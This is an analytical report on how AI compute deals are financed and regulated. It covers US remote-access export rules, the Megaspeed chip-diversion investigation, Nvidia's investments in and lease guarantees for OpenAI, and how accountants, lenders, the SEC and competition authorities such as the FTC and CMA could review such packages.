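A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. According to an article in National Law Review (2026), even chips already installed abroad can need permission if their use changes. The operator must get that permission, even if another company imported the chips.

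Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with this much compute have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report from 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived.

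There is an exception for compute used only to recommend products or content, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt from that requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. (The rule has separate provisions for the United Arab Emirates.)

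The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its rules. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the power to regulate such services. The House passed the bill but it has not become law, which makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had that power.

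BIS nevertheless claims that one part of the ban dates from 2023. It now interprets an older rule as covering chips exported to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half the computing. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review criticises this as retroactive, and a company that had relied on the earlier advice would have good reason to object.

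The rule implements only part of what Heim and colleagues proposed. It requires suppliers and data centres to keep records and check who owns their customers, and it can stop a sale. But it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, such as OpenAI's planned Ohio campus, and its limit doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is.

### From public duty to private contract

A supplier needs its customers' help to meet these duties and has to secure that help by contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that companies obtain statements about how customers will use the compute, including for model training. It also recommends contract terms that prohibit restricted use and resale, backed by rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

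Suppose an operator in Spain buys 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent, giving the tenant 7.9 million TPP, which is below the licensing limit. Before the sale, the chip supplier asks for the operator's customer checks, so the operator has to ask the tenant who owns it and what it will run. A year later the tenant wants 300 more chips at a linked site. This would raise its total to about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator must get a licence before agreeing. The supplier may not learn about the expansion unless its contract entitles it to updates.

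The clauses let the operator suspend service at once if a tenant lied about its parent company, without waiting for a government investigation. Existing contracts may not allow this. CoreWeave, for example, cannot terminate OpenAI's contract over unlawful use, though it can suspend the service on a regulator's binding demand. Until the regulator intervened, a provider with such terms might have to break either the law or its contract.

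### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before the new rule existed. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary widely. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, cites a 2025 New York Times investigation that put them at roughly $2 billion. The Tech Portal gives more than $4.8 billion over two years. In a letter reported by A News, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren put the figure at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. The sources may differ in whether they count purchases through other companies. Shilov also reported that a Chinese gaming and cloud company had created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023, and that Nvidia denied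 Megaspeed had ties to China.

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments' statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

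According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company's general counsel had stopped the sales after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections of shipments. Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible.

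Senators pressed Huang on a November 2025 interview, given months after the no-sell decision, in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion". He defended his past statements as truthful, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In his opening statement, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

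The other official inquiries have not settled the main question either. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia is also investigating. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, which means they need a licence to obtain US exports. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the stated ground was a risk of diversion, not a finding that Megaspeed had diverted anything. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), Megaspeed told reporters that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

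The case somewhat supports relying on suppliers, because Nvidia banned sales to Megaspeed 17 months before the government listed it. But Nvidia acted only after Commerce had asked for its records, and by then it had sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of chips. Huang testified that he had known of government investigations since sometime in 2024.

The ban may also have had gaps. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He asked whether the ban covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries, a question the departments' statement did not address. If he is right, a list that blocks sales to a company but not to its affiliates does little.

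The new rule would have helped with some of this, because Nvidia would have had to ask for Megaspeed's customer checks, and a refusal would have counted against the sale. Paper checks are much weaker against smuggling, because a dishonest buyer can supply convincing documents and then move the machines. Huang blamed a supply chain in which the chips may pass to a "customers' customers' customer". Inspectors or tracking technology would have to detect the smuggling that paper checks miss. Nvidia says it now has tracking software, called Fleet Intelligence, to help with this.

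### What lenders can require

A loan agreement usually contains covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave while the debt is outstanding. If the borrower breaks an important covenant, the lender may be able to demand early repayment. The agreement also sets drawdown conditions, which the borrower must meet before receiving each instalment of the loan. On large construction projects, an independent engineer often inspects the work and certifies that it is on track before the lender pays.

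To address the remote-access rule, Katten advises lenders to check export compliance before they lend and to add covenants and default triggers to their loans. Lenders have their own money at stake, because a data centre that loses its main tenant to an export ban may be unable to repay.

Project finance offers a precedent for using loans to protect people outside the contract. In 2003 ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social standards for large projects. Banks that follow them require the borrower to assess the harm a project could do and plan how to limit it. For the riskiest projects, an independent expert reviews the assessment, and the borrower promises in the loan agreement to follow the plan. Independent monitoring can continue after the project opens.

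It is harder to show that the principles changed what companies built. Banks publish how many projects they financed in each risk category, but those counts don't show what the banks made borrowers change. A borrower that dislikes the conditions can also look for another lender.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States is a discouraging example. Many of its lenders had adopted the principles, but the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe argued that the pipeline threatened its water and sacred sites. At the time, the principles largely relied on compliance with local law for projects in rich countries. ING, DNB and BNP Paribas sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but the pipeline opened that June. The dispute did help bring about a revision that asked banks to look beyond local law in rich countries as well.

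A similar covenant for AI might require the developer to pass an independent safety evaluation before each drawdown. Many loan agreements are confidential, so it is uncertain whether any compute loan already includes one. The protections that Clifford Chance and Katten describe concern service levels, supply contracts and export law, all of which directly affect repayment.

A safety covenant in the loan for Anthropic's TPU deal would face two practical problems. The borrower is the special purpose vehicle, which trains no models, so the covenant would have little effect unless Anthropic made a matching promise in its lease. The lender would also be reluctant to enforce the covenant, because stopping Anthropic from using the racks after a failed evaluation would also stop the rent that repays the loan. Withholding money for racks not yet bought would cost the lender less, so a drawdown condition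 is more credible than a threat to end the whole loan.

### When the enforcer profits from the customer

Suppliers have a similar conflict of interest, and owning shares in the developer makes it worse. In the invented 5 GW example, the supplier has paid $20 billion for the developer's shares by the end of the second step and expects another $105 billion of equipment orders. If the supplier then discovers a serious violation, reporting it could reduce the value of the shares and end the orders.

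A large penalty could outweigh the profit from staying silent about a violation, but only if the supplier expects the authorities to find out. Suppose the supplier would make $15 billion on the next step of the deal and has a one-in-five chance of being caught if it ignores the violation. Any fine below $75 billion would leave it better off, on average, staying silent. The threat of prison for executives, or of losing the right to export, may therefore deter more than a fine.

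Ownership may also help, because a large shareholder may see internal information that an ordinary supplier does not, and it wants to prevent a scandal that would destroy its investment. This is a good reason to make investors share what they know, but a weak reason to let them decide whether a violation matters.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that many leading developers have close ties to their compute providers. A supplier can have a conflict of interest even without owning shares in a developer. Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, according to The Tech Portal, and it stood to lose sales if the limits took effect.

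The remote-access rule reduces the supplier's discretion by treating a data centre's failure to answer as a reason to presume a violation. But when the data centre does answer, the supplier is still the first to judge whether the answer is good enough to go ahead with the sale. An independent inspector who reports directly to BIS, and whose fee does not depend on the sale, could make that judgement instead and would be less tempted to accept a weak answer.

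## How can an investment and a purchase be judged as one transaction?

Even an independent inspector who looks only at the sale will miss part of the deal. The seller may also have bought the customer's shares or guaranteed its rent, and either can change what the sale is worth. Package review examines these transactions together. This is hard because the form of a seller's support can change, as Nvidia's support for OpenAI did twice in less than a year.

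### From a letter of intent to a guarantee

In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". If the instalments were equal, which the announcement did not specify, they would come to $10 billion per gigawatt, the same ratio as in the invented 5 GW example. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks. In its own announcement, Nvidia (2025) listed the investment among its forward-looking statements, which it told investors were not guarantees.

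Investors still took the plan seriously. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, reported that Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news and that analysts thought the deal could bring in as much as $500 billion of revenue. On 2 December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told a conference that the companies "still haven't completed a definitive agreement". Nvidia had already warned in a quarterly report that the investment might never happen, and it gave the same warning about a planned $10 billion investment in Anthropic. Kress added that Nvidia had not relied on the new OpenAI plan in its sales outlook. OpenAI was then still getting Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

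In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. This was a firm investment, unlike the September plan, but it was less than a third of the amount in the headlines.

In August 2026 Nvidia signed guarantees for OpenAI's leases at the Ohio campus, capped at $105 billion in total. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, sets out the terms from Nvidia's notice to the SEC. Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or otherwise fails to make its payments. Because these are residual value guarantees, Nvidia would generally owe only the shortfall after the landlord, SB Energy, had relet or sold the building. In a hypothetical case where the guaranteed value was $12 billion and a new lease brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $5 billion. Nvidia could also take over the lease.

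In its next quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said that SB Energy will build the site in nine phases and that each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease starts. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. The guaranteed amount should shrink over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

| Date | Nvidia's support for OpenAI | Form | What bound Nvidia |
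|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Investment in stages, as 10 GW enters service | Nothing yet, since this was a letter of intent |
| December 2025 | The same plan | The same | Still no definitive agreement |
| Early 2026 | $30 billion | Shares | An agreement to buy the shares |
| August 2026 | Up to $105 billion | Guarantees on leases for about 4.25 GW | Signed guarantees, each generally effective once its lease starts |

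Adding these amounts together would be a mistake because the $100 billion was a plan, the $30 billion is an investment, and the $105 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay if things go wrong.

### How to review a package

No regulator has published a manual for reviewing such packages, but a reviewer can start by listing every payment, promise and right that passes between the parties, including parties who signed only one of the contracts. For Ohio, the list would include OpenAI's rent, its chip purchases, Nvidia's guarantees, and OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays under them. Nvidia (2026) also announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, in which OpenAI already owns shares.

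The list should also include unsigned deals, at least until the reviewer knows their outcome. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) mentions press reports of separate talks on financing up to $350 billion of chips for the site. If those talks lead to a contract, it could matter more than the lease guarantees.

The reviewer then asks whether each item would have happened without the others. Nvidia itself has linked the guarantees to the choice of chips, telling investors in its quarterly report that the site will exclusively host Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, "in exchange for the guarantees". The link to the $1.5 billion investment is less certain. Nvidia announced the investment and the guarantees on the same day, which is only weak evidence that one depended on the other. A clause cancelling the investment if the guarantees fell through,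 or a board paper weighing the investment against the orders it might bring, would be much better evidence.

Next, the reviewer values the shares and guarantees as an unconnected investor or bank would, and adjusts the price of the hardware for any difference. Finally, the reviewer works out who would lose money if demand for computing turned out lower than expected.

### Finding the effective price

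In the 5 GW example, the developer pays the supplier $35 billion for the hardware in each step, and the supplier buys $10 billion of the developer's shares. The effective price of the hardware is:

effective price = stated price − (amount paid for the shares − market value of the shares)

If the shares are worth $10 billion, the supplier has provided finance but no discount, and the effective price is still $35 billion. If they are worth only $6 billion, the supplier has overpaid by $4 billion, which amounts to a hidden price cut of 11.4%. Over all five steps, the hidden cut would total $20 billion.

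| Market value of the shares | Hidden price cut | Effective price of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | $35 billion |
| $6 billion | $4 billion (11.4%) | $31 billion |
| $13 billion | None; the developer pays $3 billion extra | $38 billion |

In the last row, the developer sells its shares for less than they are worth, perhaps because it badly needs the chips. A supplier can also transfer value to the developer through its own shares, as AMD did when it gave OpenAI a warrant.

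A gap of this size could arise unintentionally. Suppose the supplier agrees at signing to pay $100 a share at every step, and by the third step the shares are worth $60. Its $10 billion then buys 100 million shares worth $6 billion. If the contract had instead set each step's price at the current market price, there would be no discount. The reviewer therefore needs to see both the amount of the investment and the clause that sets the share price.

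An unlisted company is harder to value. The usual evidence is the share price in its latest funding round. That price is most convincing when investors with nothing to sell to the company also paid it for the same class of shares. If the biggest investors in the round are all suppliers, the price may partly reflect the orders they hope to win.

The supplier's investment can affect the purchase even when the hardware is sold at a fair price. Without the $10 billion, the developer might have bought less hardware or waited, so a finding of "no discount" shows only that the stated price is accurate.

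### What a guarantee is worth

A free guarantee also lowers the effective price by the fee an independent guarantor would have charged. It is easy to overlook because no money changes hands at signing.

One way to estimate the fee is to compare interest rates with and without the guarantee. In Anthropic's TPU deal, the interest rate on the debt that Broadcom guarantees is 2.75 percentage points lower than on the debt it does not. On $30 billion, the guarantee is worth at most $825 million a year, because part of the gap reflects the order of repayment.

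The other way is to estimate the expected loss. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI fails while the full $105 billion is in force, and that reletting leaves a shortfall of 40% of that amount. The expected cost to Nvidia is 10% × 40% × $105 billion, or $4.2 billion. If the shortfall is 80%, the expected cost doubles to $8.4 billion. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the hardware for 4.25 GW would cost about $149 billion, so the guarantee would be worth roughly 3% to 6% of the hardware. (The true figure depends on the repayment schedule, because the full cap will not apply for the whole term.)

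The 80% case matters because the two risks are connected. OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing was weak, which is also when a new tenant would be hardest to find. State of AI makes this point and adds that nobody has had to relet a purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts, so there are no past prices for comparison. Huang argues that many other customers could use the site because Nvidia's systems run many kinds of work. That is plausible if OpenAI fails through its own mistakes, but less so if the whole market shrinks.

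Nvidia could have good commercial reasons to take the risk. Its gross profit was 75% of revenue in the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, $149 billion of hardware would bring in about $112 billion of gross profit, far more than the expected cost of the guarantee in either case. A fair comparison would include only the profit from sales that Nvidia would not have made without the guarantee, but even a small part of the $112 billion could justify the risk.

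### Who loses if demand fails

Suppose the developer in the 5 GW example collapses after two steps. The supplier has received $70 billion for hardware and spent $20 billion on shares that are now worthless. It has also lost $105 billion of expected sales, for which it may already have ordered parts. The project's lenders are left with used equipment and a half-empty site. The supplier is still $50 billion ahead in cash before its manufacturing costs, so its shares in the developer give it only a limited stake in the outcome.

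In Ohio, Nvidia takes on more of the landlord's risk. It would cover the shortfall on the leases up to the cap, and SB Energy and its lenders would bear any loss beyond the guarantees. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia in full, but State of AI objects that the promise falls due only when OpenAI has just shown that it can't pay. This objection is mostly right, but OpenAI might miss a payment during a temporary cash shortage and repay Nvidia later, or a bankruptcy court might award Nvidia part of what it is owed.

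A fall in the value of AI companies would also directly reduce Nvidia's reported profit. In the six months to July 2026, gains on its shareholdings made up $23.7 billion of its $141.4 billion pre-tax profit, or about 17%. If its customers ran into financial trouble, its sales and investment gains would probably fall together.

### What the accounts have to show

American accounting standards already require companies to treat some linked contracts as one. Under ASC 606, the revenue standard, a seller must combine contracts that it signs with one customer at about the same time if the parties negotiated them as a package with a single commercial aim, or if the payment under one depends on the other. The standard is about sales, so accountants have to use judgement when one of the contracts is an investment.

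The same standard covers payments from a seller to its own customer. The seller must normally deduct such a payment from revenue unless it receives something distinct in return. If it pays more than that thing is worth, it must deduct the excess. By this logic, the supplier that paid $10 billion for shares worth $6 billion should deduct $4 billion and report $31 billion of revenue from the step. If the shares were worth $10 billion, it could report the full $35 billion.

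This rule doesn't fit guarantees well. In Ohio, any money would go to SB Energy, but much of the benefit goes to OpenAI, which gets a site it might not have secured on its own credit.

Under separate rules for guarantees, the guarantor must disclose the most it could have to pay, even if payment is unlikely, and must generally record a liability at the guarantee's fair value. Nvidia disclosed a maximum of $108.5 billion: $105 billion for Ohio and $3.5 billion for older guarantees for smaller cloud companies. It treats the older ones as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone defaults, and described their fair value as "not significant". That fair value could be a reasonable estimate of the likely cost, but investors can learn little from it about possible losses in a bad year. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees after the quarter had ended, so they did not affect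 that quarter's balance sheet.

Companies must also disclose important transactions with related parties, such as a firm they control or can significantly influence. Accountants usually presume significant influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes, though a board seat or heavy dependence can also indicate it. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, a $30 billion investment buys about 3.5% of the company. Nvidia could therefore be one of OpenAI's most important suppliers and a very large investor without OpenAI counting as a related party.

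Investors also cannot easily find out how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies it has financed. Nvidia reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, but does not name them. Its direct customers include manufacturers and distributors that sell to others. When OpenAI uses Nvidia chips through Microsoft, the sale can appear under Microsoft or the firm that built the servers.

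Nvidia also supports its customers in less visible ways. It has committed $36 billion to renting computing power from cloud companies that buy its systems. The commitment falls if those companies rent the capacity to others, so Nvidia acts as a customer of last resort. It also gives some buyers with strong credit between 90 days and a year to pay. A package reviewer would want to see the rental commitments and payment terms alongside the sales they support.

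### Vendor finance and sham sales

Vendor finance, in which a seller helps its customer pay, is common and lawful. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers have long helped airlines buy planes. But it can leave the seller with losses, and it can exaggerate demand even when the loan pays for real equipment. Around 2000, the telecoms-equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to young network companies, and it lost hundreds of millions of dollars when one of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001. A US bankruptcy court found in 2005 that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need in order to inflate Lucent's own revenue.

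A sham round trip goes further, because the sale's only real purpose is to be reported. AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* quotes a description of round-tripping as "sham trades with no economic substance" meant to inflate reported results. The property website Homestore did this in 2001. It paid other companies for things it did not need, and they passed the money on through advertising deals until it came back to Homestore, which recorded it as revenue.

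To tell the two apart, a reviewer would check whether the goods arrived, whether the customer uses them, and whether hidden side agreements excuse the customer from paying, which would be a serious warning sign. The reviewer would also check how much of the money comes from other sources. In the 5 GW example, even if every dollar of the share purchase returns to the supplier, the developer must still get $25 billion of the $35 billion hardware bill elsewhere. If the supplier had instead bought $35 billion of shares and the racks sat unused in a warehouse, the sale would look much more like Homestore's.

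The Ohio deal is not a sham by these tests, at least on its published terms. It involves a real site, a tenant that runs one of the world's most widely used AI services, and a guarantor that could lose a lot of money. AI Now Institute wants federal authorities to investigate where such deals turn from sound investment into fraud. Investigators would need access to private contracts and emails, because the public filings would not include any side agreement.

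### The SEC inquiry into Nvidia

In November 2026 US media reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia. IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026) cites a report, based on two anonymous sources, that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. It is not known when the investigation began or exactly which issues it covers, and the SEC declined to comment. According to Business Today, the civil investigation concerns whether Nvidia misled investors, particularly in disclosures about Asia. Khaleej Times' *US investigates Nvidia accounting practices amid deepening turmoil* (2026) says the investigation is at an early stage and could end without charges.

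None of these reports establishes that the SEC is examining the OpenAI deals. Much of the press coverage concerns a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country, which removed Singapore from the breakdown, but it is unclear whether the SEC is examining that either. More broadly, the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was checking whether AI companies had fully disclosed their risks to investors.

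Nvidia then delayed its next quarterly report. On 4 December it disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, gaps serious enough that a major error might go unnoticed. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses* reports that the company blamed senior managers for setting a poor example and not reporting relationships as its policy required. Nvidia said the weaknesses had caused no errors that it had found in its published accounts. It was also reassessing some shipments to Taiwan under export rules. Analyst Gil Luria, quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia delays quarterly filing as board probes CEO Huang, export-control practices*, thought the delay most likely reflected extra disclosures after Huang's testimony to Congress. He said investors would worry more if Nvidia had to restate past results.

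Investors were already concerned about the financing deals, although the deals were not among the reasons for the delay. Business Today reports that Kress, then interim chief executive, promised in November that Nvidia would be far more selective about such deals.

### Risks beyond the parties

Honest accounts may show one company's exposure clearly without revealing a risk to the financial system. If several lenders rely on the same developer's rent, each loan can look safe on its own, but all of them would fail together if the developer stopped paying. The Bank for International Settlements ranked circular financing among the biggest risks to global financial stability because of this concern. In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England said it expected borrowing to pay for a large part of AI infrastructure, and warned that growing links between AI companies and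 credit markets could spread losses if share prices fell sharply.

Some of this risk is now moving from suppliers to outside lenders. In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, "subject to definitive agreements". State of AI reports that a Bank of America analyst saw this as a move away from supplier finance, while traders at Wells Fargo expected Nvidia to remain part of the financing. The Ohio guarantees, signed a week later, support the traders' view.

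A recent change in how the SEC applies its rules may make such lending easier. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required firms that package loans into securities to keep part of the risk, usually at least 5%, to give them a reason to check the loans. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that SEC staff concluded in July 2026 that this requirement does not cover certain data-centre debt. Lenders who buy that debt will have to rely more on their own checks.

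According to the AI Now Institute, four US senators, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith, have pressed the chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council to formally investigate the debt financing AI infrastructure. The council brings together the main US financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. It can collect data from across the financial system, so it could find out whether many different loans depend on the same few tenants, which no single lender can see. It can also, in some cases, place a large non-bank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but it has no general power to approve or block a chip deal.

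### Does the finance create the demand?

Hera Hyeonseo Lee, a sociologist at Binghamton University, argues in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (2026) that supplier finance makes demand for computing look larger than it is. In her main example, Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it reportedly as credits for Microsoft's own cloud. OpenAI spent the credits on training models, Microsoft recorded the use as revenue, and the growth helped to justify further investment. Lee accepts that there is also genuine demand, but she worries that governments may commit public money and decades of energy supply based on inflated figures.

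Nvidia's defenders can point to customers who are not part of the deal. OpenAI already had more than 700 million weekly users when it signed the letter of intent. Kress's remark that Nvidia's sales outlook excluded the new OpenAI plan also suggests that most of Nvidia's orders at the time did not depend on the $100 billion. On this view, the supplier's investment solves a timing problem, since the developer needs the chips before it can earn the revenue to pay for them.

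Nvidia's accounts provide a rough limit on how much of its revenue could have come directly from its own investments. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and reported $177.8 billion of revenue. If all the money spent on shares had come back as orders within those six months, it would account for 24% of revenue. The real proportion is probably lower, since companies also spend investment on staff, buildings and other suppliers. The same calculation for a year earlier gives only 1.4%.

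So direct recycling cannot account for most of Nvidia's sales, but its possible share has grown very quickly. The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. A company that has sold shares to Nvidia may find it easier to borrow from others, and the Ohio guarantees could support years of chip orders without any payment from Nvidia.

Hong calls the Ohio project a test of whether AI can earn enough outside revenue to justify the spending. Outside revenue is a better test than how busy the chips are, because a developer can keep subsidised chips busy by undercharging its customers. In the 5 GW example, the developer must find $40 billion per step beyond the supplier's investment. If that money comes from customers, the supplier has helped to meet real demand early, but if most of it comes from other investors, the orders will last only as long as those investors are willing to keep paying.

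Better disclosure would help show which is happening. Lee proposes that the SEC require cloud companies to publish the percentage of their cloud revenue that comes from firms in which they hold shares, debt or convertible securities. She thinks the agency could do this without a new law. A similar rule would be useful for chip suppliers, but it would need to be broader. Lee's wording would cover Nvidia's revenue from OpenAI, because Nvidia owns some of OpenAI's shares, but would miss revenue from a customer that Nvidia supported only by guaranteeing its rent.

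## Can competition authorities block or change an investment package?

Better disclosure would help investors judge a supplier's deals, but it would not stop any. Competition authorities can try to block an investment, make a company sell shares it already owns, or forbid it to use a supply contract to shut out rivals. They need a legal basis for acting, however, and compute packages often fall just outside the usual ones.

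### Merger control and conduct rules

Merger control covers the purchase of all or a significant part of a company. In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, however small the stake. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it, and they normally need a court order to block a deal. Buyers must notify the agencies before share purchases above a set value, currently well over $100 million, and then wait, usually for 30 days. But non-voting shares and purely passive holdings of up to 10% are exempt from notification, so a supplier can sometimes invest billions without filing.

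In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if it meets a size test and gives the buyer a new level of control over the target. The lowest level is material influence, which means the buyer can affect the target's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, which means the buyer can determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. The European Union's merger rules set a higher threshold than material influence, called "decisive influence".

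Conduct rules cover how a company behaves, whether or not it has bought anything. Tying occurs when a seller with power over one product makes customers take another as well, for example by requiring buyers of scarce chips to take networking equipment too. An exclusivity clause can be unlawful if it closes too much of a market to rivals for too long. Refusal to supply is the hardest conduct to challenge in the United States, where courts usually let even a monopolist choose its customers. British and European authorities can sometimes make a dominant company supply something its rivals cannot do without.

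Neither route is well suited to a minority stake joined to a supply contract. Suppose the developer in the 5 GW example is worth $500 billion. Each $10 billion purchase would then give the supplier 2% of the shares, for a total of about 10% after five steps. The CMA presumes material influence above 25% of the votes and rarely examines stakes below 15%, so the shares alone would probably not count as material influence. The supply contract is not an acquisition, and it may not break any conduct rule if the developer remains free to buy elsewhere. The developer might still hesitate to defy a supplier that owns about 10% of its shares and provides all its chips.

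A 1957 Supreme Court ruling suggests that US competition law can reach a supplier's minority stake in a customer. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and supplied much of its paint and fabric. The government sued in 1949, and the Court held that the stake violated the Clayton Act because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. The government did not have to prove that du Pont controlled General Motors. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is far smaller, at roughly 3.5%, but Nvidia is also a supplier investing in its customer.

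### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. It used its power to study markets, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

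The developers had promised to spend much of this money with their investors, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud, more than Google had invested in Anthropic, and at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud, not counting any promise attached to Amazon's latest $4 billion investment. The internal documents suggested that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, though at least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. One company put the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

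Control rights varied between the partnerships. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

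Cloud companies also learned a lot about the developers' businesses. One saw weekly revenue trends and updates on customers. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future needs for AI infrastructure. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

The FTC staff took no position on whether any of this was illegal, and they had no evidence from rival developers or other cloud companies. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. Ferguson, who now leads the agency, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies structure deals to license technology and hire staff in order to avoid merger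 review, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*.

### Three British reviews, no jurisdiction

The CMA went further than the FTC by opening merger reviews of the same three partnerships, but each time it concluded that it had no jurisdiction. Its case pages *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) and *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) list the dates of those two reviews, and PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI* reports when the Amazon review began.

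| Partnership | Call for comments | Formal inquiry | Decision | Total time | Why the CMA had no jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 8 December 2023 | 4 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 453 days | Influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 24 April 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 27 September 2024 | 156 days | Too little UK turnover and market share |
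| Google and Anthropic | 30 July 2024 | 24 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 112 days | No material influence |

The CMA's Microsoft review took almost 15 months, but its formal stage lasted one day. The statutory limit of 40 working days for a first-phase inquiry starts only at the formal launch, so the CMA had no fixed deadline for nearly all of its work.

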